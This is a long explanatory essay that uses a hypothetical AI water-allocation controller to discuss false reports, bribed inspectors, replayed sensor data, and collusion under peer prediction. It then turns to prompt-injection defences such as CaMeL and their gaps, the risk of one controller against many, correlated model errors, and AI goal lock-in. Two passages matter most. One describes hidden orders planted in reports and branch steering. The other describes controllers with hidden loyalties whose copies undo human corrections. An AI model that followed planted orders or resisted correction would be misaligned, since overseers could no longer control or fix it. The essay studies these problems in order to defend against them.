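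The 10% figure holds only if inspectors recognise every lie. If they recognise only half, the board has to inspect 20% of reports. A heavier penalty allows fewer inspections. With L = 99, inspecting 1% of reports is enough. But the board can't take away water that people need to live, and a heavy penalty does serious harm if an inspector mistakes an honest report for a lie.

Inspectors may also take bribes. In the example, an inspector who discovers a lie decides whether the district gains 1 or loses 9, so the district would pay up to 10 for his silence. If a bribe costs b, the average gain from lying is g − pb. The table shows how often the board must inspect to make lying unprofitable.

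| Cost of a bribe | Inspection rate at which lying stops paying |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |
| Less than 1 | None |

A heavier penalty doesn't help if the district can cheaply bribe the inspector, because the district then never pays it. The board can instead send a second inspector to repeat some of the visits. The same formula applies to the first inspector. If he could gain 10 from a bribe and lose 90 if the second inspector exposes him, the board has to repeat more than 10% of his visits. That adds only about one visit a week, but the second inspector must be someone neither the district nor the first inspector can bribe.

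A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a trial in which auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the trial changed several things at once, it's hard to say which mattered most.

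The formula can also be too optimistic. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied road building in Indonesian villages. When the chance of a government audit rose from 4% to 100%, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points, but much still went missing, probably because audits didn't always lead to punishment. A water board that inspects often but rarely punishes should expect a similar result.

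### Testing the gauges

The controller can test some of its gauges without an inspector by making a small, secret change and checking whether the measurements respond as they should. Engineers call one version of this physical watermarking.

Suppose the controller adjusts a valve at random times, sometimes raising the reservoir's water level by 1 centimetre and sometimes lowering it by the same amount. The reading normally varies by about 5 centimetres, so a single test provides almost no evidence. But after 400 tests, a working gauge will show an average response of about 1 centimetre in the expected direction, with a standard error of 0.25 centimetres, while a gauge replaying old readings will show an average of about 0. The controller can therefore tell the two apart fairly reliably.

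Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, recorded normal readings and played them back while it changed the centrifuges' speed. A random test signal could have revealed that the readings were not live.

The test fails if the attacker can see the valve commands as well as change the readings, because he can then calculate the response those commands should produce and add it to the readings. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) is part of a line of research on preventing this by changing how the system behaves in ways the attacker can't predict, so that his calculations soon become outdated.

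A test like this also can't detect a constant error. If a gauge always reads 20 centimetres too high, its readings will still rise and fall by 1 centimetre at the right times. To find the error, somebody has to go to the dam and measure the water level.

The board can test district offices in a similar way. If it has already measured how much water one village uses, it can ask the district office for that figure without revealing that it knows the answer. This works only as long as the office can't tell which questions are tests.

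### Reports that nobody can check

Some questions have no correct answer that an inspector could measure, such as whether a shortage caused hardship. If the board paid two observers whenever their reports agreed, they would do best by always giving the same answer, whatever they saw. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to remove this incentive. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005).

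One simple rule comes from Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). Suppose two observers visit 100 villages, half of which suffered hardship, and each observer judges a village correctly 80% of the time. The rule rewards them with a score equal to the rate at which they agree about the same village minus the rate at which their answers match on different villages.

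| How both observers answer | Agreement on the same village | Agreement on different villages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| "Hardship" every time | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| "Hardship" for even-numbered villages only | 100% | 50% | 50 |

If one observer is honest, the other does best by being honest too. Always answering "hardship" would earn 0, and giving the opposite of the honest answer would earn −18. But if they collude by agreeing on a meaningless code, they earn almost three times as much as they would by telling the truth, without having to visit the villages (bottom row).

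People do coordinate in this way. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams had people play a repeated game online under a peer prediction rule. The players learned to coordinate on answers that contained no useful information, whereas most players without the rule were consistently truthful. Their rule differed from the one in the table, but the result suggests a board should be careful about paying for agreement when people would tell the truth anyway.

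District offices would be poor observers because they know one another and care about how much water they get as well as about the payment. The board could use observers from outside the region who don't know who their partners are. It could also use decoupled feedback and ask about a plan after it has ended, when the districts have less to gain from a false answer.

### Reports that contain orders

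Better gauges and inspections can expose false information in a report, but the report may also contain a hidden instruction. Training alone can't make a model reliably ignore such instructions. A stricter approach is to give the model that reads the report no power to act.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops it further. In the water system, it would work as follows:

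1. A planning model reads the board's instructions but no district reports. It writes a short program for the week, such as "get each district's need from its report, then calculate equal shares".
2. A reading model receives the text of each report and returns the need as a number. It can't operate anything.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a label to every value to show where it came from and who may see it.
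4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against rules that the board has approved. One rule might be that no report from a district can open the main dam.

If District 7's report contains a hidden order to open the dam, only the reading model receives it. The planning model has already written the program, which contains no step for opening the dam.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) distinguishes between separating the models, which prevents an attacker from choosing the actions, and the labels, which restrict what the system can do with the attacker's data. Neither protection verifies that District 7 really needs 20 units, so the report can still cause a false allocation, but it can't take over the controller.

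*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the same principle to security research from the 1970s, which held that a program that has read untrusted data should not be able to authorise important actions. The paper also repeats the long-standing requirements that software enforcing such a rule must check every action, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify.

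#### Measured security and lost usefulness

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling email and making payments, with attacks planted in the data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in its developers' tests, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. There were no successful attacks of the type CaMeL was designed to stop.

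*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger loss of usefulness. In its tests, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The developers of a competing system ran these tests and had to adapt CaMeL's software to do so. The loss depends a lot on the set-up, so a water board would have to measure it on its own tasks.

CaMeL makes a system less useful because the planning model must write the whole program before it sees any data, which is a bigger problem when the next step depends on what the system finds. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Weekly water allocation is much more predictable, so a controller would probably lose less. It would lose the most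 in an emergency nobody had planned for, which is also when the board would most need it.

The protection can also fail between agents. Suppose one agent reads the district reports, another sends orders to the pumping stations, and both run CaMeL. If the first agent's summary becomes part of the second agent's instructions, the second agent can end up trusting an order hidden in a report. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) proved that this weakness exists in nearly any system where agents with access to untrusted data give one another tasks. The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels.

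The tests covered five models, with 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successes without protection came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even when unprotected, so these attacks are a weak test of the strongest models. Even with no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate for one model could be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, if all 100 districts planted an attack every week, one would succeed about every two and a half weeks.

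On a separate set of professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. If this trend continues, the protection will lower the success rate less as planning models improve.

#### What the separation leaves open

An attacker who can't add a step to the program may still influence which of its steps the controller takes. Suppose the program opens a spillway if a report mentions a flood. A false flood report would then open the spillway, even though it contains no instructions. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and the extra checks they tried did not reliably prevent it. The board could require several gauges to confirm the flood before the spillway opens, but an agent that clicks on web pages has no equivalent readings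 to check.

The labels can also be wrong from the start. If a clerk copies a paragraph from District 7's report into the board's instructions, the system will treat it as coming from the board. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have paid too little attention to who assigns the first label.

The interpreter needs checking too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the programs the interpreter runs, written in a limited form of Python, are hard to analyse, and it recommends a simpler language designed for security. The *CaMeLoT* system (2026) aims to verify a plan before it runs, rather than only checking each action as it comes up.

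Narisetty and colleagues report that defences that rely on the model itself have mostly failed against attackers who adapt to them, while defences that restrict the model's actions from outside have worked in the few tests against such attackers so far.

### A layered design for the water controller

The board could combine these methods because each fails for a different reason. A reasonable design would have the following parts:

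- Each reservoir has seven gauges that sign their readings, with no more than three from any one supplier. The controller uses the median and checks it against inflow and outflow.
- Valve movements at random times test whether the readings are live, and staff measure the level by hand every month.
- District offices submit their needs as numbers in a signed form. A separate model reads any written remarks and can return only a few fixed types of answer.
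- The interpreter refuses any large valve change that depends on a single source.
- The board draws ten districts a week for inspection, and a second team from outside the region repeats one of the visits.
- If the sources disagree, the controller keeps the last confirmed allocation and calls the staff.

Suppose District 7 reports that it needs 20 units when it needs 10. If the inspectors can recognise the lie, it has a 35% chance of going undetected through ten weeks of random inspections and about a 10% chance through 22. Meanwhile, the interpreter may block the increase, and the board can use the signed records to identify which allocations it has to correct.

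An attacker who can't get the controller to accept false data may still be able to exploit the last part of the design by making the sources disagree, so that the controller keeps using an old allocation. The board should therefore choose a fallback that the region could tolerate for several weeks.

A small lie could go undetected for much longer. If District 7 reports 10.2 units instead of 10, no inspector could confidently call it false. The district would gain about 0.18 units a week, which adds up to slightly more than a week's supply over a year.

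The design would also fail if everyone who knew the truth had a reason to hide it, as in the Soviet cotton fraud. Inspectors from outside the region make this less likely, but they may rely on local people to show them where to look. The board could not detect an honest mistake that all its sources share, such as a village missing from an old map.

Even perfect inputs can't protect the districts from a controller with a hidden loyalty or a corrupted objective, because the controller would use them to pursue the wrong goal more accurately.

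## Is one controller safer than many, and can it stay uncorrupted for centuries?

Since no defence can guarantee that a controller stays uncorrupted, the water board might want to limit the damage a corrupted one can do. It could split the 100 districts equally among ten controllers. But it would then have to protect ten systems instead of one, and the controllers would have to share a river.

The arguments on both sides are mostly theoretical, although researchers have recently measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes. The claim that AI systems could keep their goals for millions of years has only theoretical support.

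### The case for one controller

A board with one controller can spend its whole security budget on it. If the board can afford ten security engineers, all ten can check the same system and one another's work, whereas ten controllers would get one engineer each. Auditors would also need to inspect only one set of weights, instructions and logs, and repair each flaw only once.

A single controller also has no rivals competing for water. If ten controllers shared a river and each of the nine upstream held back 5% of the water it should pass on, only 63% of the proper amount would reach the tenth. In a drought, a region might also stop requiring human approval for large valve changes, because a neighbour without that rule could take the water first.

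Bostrom makes this argument about rivalry on a world scale. He thinks a singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may not be able to, such as arms races, which are costly even without a war. One created early enough could also stop a state or group from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else. He doesn't claim that a singleton would be easier to defend or inspect, and he warns that trying to create one by force could be dangerous.

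### The case for many

Bostrom also gives the main objection, that "all the eggs are in one basket". When an ordinary state goes wrong, some of its people can leave, and other states may overtake it or intervene. Flourishing neighbours also give its reformers a model to follow. None of this would help people living under a bad singleton. A good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

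A large controller is also a more attractive target than a small one. Suppose corrupting any controller costs an attacker 50, and he gains 1 for each district it runs. He would lose 40 by corrupting a controller with 10 districts but make 50 from one with 100. Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, argued that powerful tools will always attract people who want power, including organised criminals, and that no protection against misuse is completely reliable.

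Helbing's other main argument is that central control is dangerous even without an attacker, because nobody knows how to choose the right goal for a whole society and the harm from a bad choice may take years to appear. If everyone has adopted the same goal by then, the result could be a disaster. He therefore recommends spreading the risk, as an investor does, and letting each automated system affect only a small part of the whole. He also recommends that engineers build in breaking points that stop failures from spreading. In the water system, a breaking point might be a channel too narrow for one region to drain another. The essay offers arguments rather than measurements, and Helbing accepts that central control works well for some problems.

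*Will World Government Rot?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, discusses similar risks in world government. Hanson grants that a world government could prevent wars and deal with global problems, but expects that without outside competition it would be freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself. He also asks whether it would decay as large software systems do. As programmers adapt these systems to new needs, once-separate parts come to depend on one another and every change becomes expensive, so the owners usually end up replacing the whole system. A water board could replace a decayed controller with a design used by a neighbouring board, but a world controller would have no neighbour whose design could replace it.

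Hanson raises decay as a possibility without predicting it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says the most worrisome scenario is a world government that works well but has the wrong values. It could prevent rivals from emerging and keep its residents content while civilisation slowly declined.

### One large risk or ten smaller ones

Suppose that concentrated defence gives the single controller a 1% chance of corruption each year, while each of the ten smaller controllers has a 10% chance. Suppose also that the board discovers and repairs every corruption by the end of the year.

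| Arrangement | Average corruptions in 100 years | Chance that all 100 districts are affected at once, in at least one of the 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1 | 63% |
| Ten independent controllers | 100 | 0.000001% |
| Ten controllers with a 2% common cause | 118 | 87% |

If a single controller has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year, it has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through a century uncorrupted. If ten independent controllers each have a 10% chance of failing each year, individual failures are far more common, but the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

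That tiny figure holds only if the controllers fail independently. In the bottom row, all ten share a base model, the general model that developers adapt for a particular job, and there is a 2% chance each year that someone corrupts it. The yearly chance that all ten fail together is then 2%, 200 million times as high. Making each controller safer individually would hardly reduce that chance.

A single controller built on the same base model would share the 2% risk, bringing its total risk to about 3% a year, or 95% over the century. Ten controllers would therefore still be slightly less likely to all fail at once than the single controller would be to fail, but the board would also have to deal with about a hundred smaller failures.

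Independent controllers can also do more damage in total. Over the century, the single controller is corrupted once, affecting 100 districts, while the ten are corrupted 100 times in total, affecting ten districts each time. If every corruption lasts equally long, the ten do ten times as much damage. To limit the damage to the single controller's level, the board would have to repair their corruptions ten times as quickly. Comparing neighbours would help, but in the earlier example it cut the detection time from 605 days to 105, less than a sixfold improvement.

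The best argument for ten controllers is therefore that some losses are much worse when they happen everywhere at once. If one region's harvest fails, the other nine can send food, but no region has food to spare if all ten harvests fail.

### Whether different AI models fail together

The 2% figure is invented. Nobody seems to have measured how likely a single attack is to corrupt several companies' models, but researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistake.

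The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | If the models had picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

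Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more than others. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A board that wants ten good controllers may therefore find that the best models on the market are also the most alike.

Controllers from different suppliers may also share an origin that the buyer doesn't know about. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. They also found that a model used to grade others overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Controllers that inspect one another could also approve mistakes they share.

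Two studies support the finding about different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. In other research, the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

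A simple formula shows what such a correlation does to a group. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average forecast is as good as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of r = 0.77, ten AI forecasters are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, compared with about 3.6 for ten people at r = 0.2, which is in the middle of the human range. If ten AI controllers each forecast the spring rains, the other nine forecasts would add very little to the first.

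A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

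In 1986, long before language models, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar problem. They tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written to the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports two recent experiments on programs written by AI. One repeated Knight and Leveson's task with 48 programs and also found substantial shared failure. In the other, taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

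How strong these correlations look depends partly on what they are compared with. Suppose two models each get 20% of the questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4%. But suppose half the questions are so easy that neither model misses any, and each model gets 40% of the hard half wrong. Even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, both will be wrong on 16% of those questions, or 8% of the total, which is twice the expected figure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what counts as independence and on which models and questions are studied.

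For the board, 8% is the relevant number in either case, because a drought that is hard for one controller to predict will probably be hard for the others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) similarly proposes judging a set of models by the chance that they all fail on the same case, instead of by each model's error rate. But the remedy depends on why the controllers agree. A different model may help if the errors come from shared training, but if the question itself is hard, the board needs better information.

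Choosing models for their differences can help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce text by compressing their answers. If two answers share many patterns, compressing them together produces a file only slightly larger than compressing one alone. For example, if each answer compresses to 100 bytes, a pair that compresses to 130 has much in common, while a pair that compresses to 190 has little. The researchers also corrected for similarities that remained when they shuffled the text.

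They then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests. Their score is 0 when the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 when they agree as much as possible. The score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Careful selection might therefore remove about half of the excess agreement, though the study didn't test whether a group chosen this way would be more reliable. Comparing the meanings of the answers didn't help to find pairs with less excess agreement.

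All of these studies are about mistakes, and models from different companies are more likely to share mistakes than a planted loyalty. The evidence applies best to false inputs, since a report that misleads one model will often mislead the others. A board that wants independence therefore probably needs at least one check that doesn't involve a language model, such as a fixed formula or an engineer with a measuring pole.

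### Keeping a goal for millions of years

Ten controllers can contain a failure for a while, but even a small yearly risk becomes large over centuries. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that the risk need not continue forever. It argues that once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, it will be possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set up this institution and let it defend itself.

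The first part of the argument is that keeping several copies of a goal can protect it from accidental changes. Computers store a goal as a long series of ones and zeros. Suppose each digit has a 1% chance of changing by accident between two checks. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong digit falls to 0.03%. With 11 copies, it is about one in two billion. The same method can protect calculations if several machines carry out each step and pass on the most common result. The hardware needed for each step grows slowly with the length of the calculation, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs only about twice as much per step as one with a million.

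This works only if the errors are independent, as Forethought points out. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would keep copies in distant places. If ten sites each had an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and the institution rebuilt any site it lost, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10²⁰. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase the goal.

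A written goal can't cover every future situation, so the institution could also store whole AI systems that had discussed the difficult cases with its founders. When a new dilemma came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of one of these systems and ask for its judgement.

Perfect storage doesn't stop drift. Forethought suggests two main remedies. The first is to restore a tested version often. If the water controller returned to its original state every Monday, it would never have more than a week of new experience, and engineers could test its behaviour over one week much more thoroughly than over 30 years. The second, for jobs that need a longer memory, is to have copies that have seen less of the new information supervise the experienced system. These copies might not be able to judge every decision, but they could block a catastrophic one, and a copy that had never read District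 7's petitions could not have been swayed by them.

Forethought considers the arguments about storage and resisting outside disruption solid. It is less sure that AI systems would pursue the stored goal faithfully, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system a chosen goal, and Forethought has no argument that rules out every source of drift. Even so, it thinks an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to. It is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by halting progress altogether.

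Helbing, by contrast, thought that a government could probably run a society by surveillance, manipulation and coercion, but not well or for long, because modern societies are too complex. Forethought replies to doubts of this kind by listing why past regimes fell, such as foreign invasion, the death of leaders and the disloyalty of soldiers. A world institution staffed by loyal AI systems would face none of these. This weakens the historical evidence against long stability, without providing evidence that such an institution would last.

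### Perfect copies of a false belief

Error correction protects the controller's data, including false data. Suppose 11 distant sites each calculate the allocation from District 7's false report of 20 units. All 11 arrive at 17.8 units and store every digit correctly, so their unanimous vote doesn't reveal that the report was false.

Forethought concedes that error correction can't prevent unpredictable changes that come from processing data correctly, though it means changes in a system's goals rather than lies in its inputs. Its remedies were designed for changes in goals and work less well against lies.

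Voting among copies of the controller reduces random errors, but it can make an attack on a shared weakness more likely to succeed. Suppose a misleading petition has a 40% chance of persuading any one copy. If 101 copies read it and decide independently, the chance that it persuades a majority is only about 2%. But if the petition is slightly better and has a 60% chance with each copy, it persuades a majority about 98% of the time. Forethought therefore recommends voting only for drift that is effectively random. When copies disagree systematically, it expects the institution could usually find the reason and change the design, or could fall back on a safe option. But if all the copies believe the same false report, there is no disagreement to prompt an investigation.

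Restoring the controller each Monday has a similar limit. It erases the false report from the controller's memory, but the controller will make the same mistake when it reads the next one. Restoring may also erase the evidence that would expose a slow change, such as a gauge that reads slightly higher every month. The board could keep old readings in a separate archive, but the controller would then have to learn from the archive, including any false entries.

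Supervisors that know less are harder to mislead because they haven't seen the false reports, but they also can't tell that the reports are false. Supervisors can stop the controller from emptying a reservoir, but they can't find out how much water District 7 really needs without an independent source.

Distance doesn't protect the copies from a deliberate attack either. If all the sites run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to change every copy on the same day. Forethought says cybersecurity is its main uncertainty about outside threats, and it accepts that a hack might cause worldwide problems in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one. It also admits that a single interpreter of the goal would be a single point of failure, and suggests using several that settle their disagreements before anyone acts. That would help against an isolated fault,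 but given the evidence on correlated errors, interpreters built from similar models might agree on the same mistake.

### Preserving the wrong goal

A controller that perfectly preserves its objective will also preserve a corrupted objective. Suppose an official lowers the shortage threshold from 50 litres to 30, and the board makes the controller permanent before anyone notices. Every backup now contains the lower figure. If an engineer changes it back to 50, the supervising copies compare the new figure with the backups, treat the change as drift and restore the 30. They would also undo an attempt to remove a hidden loyalty that was already in the weights when the controller became permanent.

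As a rough calculation, suppose the controller becomes corrupted after an average of 100 years of sound operation, and each corruption lasts 20 years before the board repairs it. Over the long run, it is corrupted for 20 of every 120 years, or a sixth of the time. If the board makes the objective permanent at an arbitrary moment, there is a one in six chance that the controller is already corrupted and will stay so forever.

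Permanence therefore doesn't reduce the average amount of corruption in this example. It replaces occasional periods of corruption with a gamble on whether the controller is always corrupt or never corrupt. The board can improve its odds by auditing the controller first. If the audit would detect half of all corruptions, and the board goes ahead only when the audit finds none, the chance of preserving a corrupted objective falls from 17% to 9%. That is still a high risk for an irreversible decision.

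Formation Research, a group that studies how undesirable features of society could become permanent, agrees with Forethought that digital systems could preserve a goal without error, and sees this as the danger. It proposes several ways to weaken such a system:

- adding random errors to its weights while it runs
- designing it to accept corrections to its goal
- making it restart regularly or stop working after a set time.

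Each of these measures has a weakness. Random errors would also make the controller worse at delivering water, as Formation Research acknowledges. A system that can redesign itself could remove a built-in restart. A restart also helps only if somebody else can take charge while the system is down. Otherwise the system will come back with the same objective, which is why Forethought recommends restarts as a way to keep a goal unchanged.

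Rivals are another possible safeguard. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, thinks advanced technology could remove most of the past causes of change in societies, such as ageing, natural disasters and the turnover of generations. He considers competition between societies the most likely to survive. It could still end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, or if the major powers divided up territory and agreed not to attack each other. He calls his discussion underdeveloped and says he is far from confident in it.

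Karnofsky also points out that a society that wants to stay open to change has to keep making that choice, while a few years under a government that wants permanence could be enough to prevent later change. Even if only 1% of governments would choose permanence, and each government lasted ten years, the chance that at least one had done so would reach 63% after 1,000 years.

Forethought treats feasibility and desirability as separate questions. It makes no claim about how likely people are to build such an institution, and it says that one with badly chosen values could be an existential catastrophe. But it thinks some stability may be good, for example to protect basic rights or to prevent somebody worse from making their values permanent. It also says an institution could become more stable gradually, over decades or centuries, so its founders wouldn't have to decide everything at the start.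 That would give a water board more time to find a corrupted objective, but no one might notice when the last chance to correct it had passed.

The version Forethought finds plausibly good is an institution that resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For the water board, this would mean protecting the procedure for amending the objective more strongly than the objective itself. A vote could then correct the 30-litre threshold at any time. But if five members had already captured the board when it made the procedure permanent, the copies would protect their majority just as they would an honest one.
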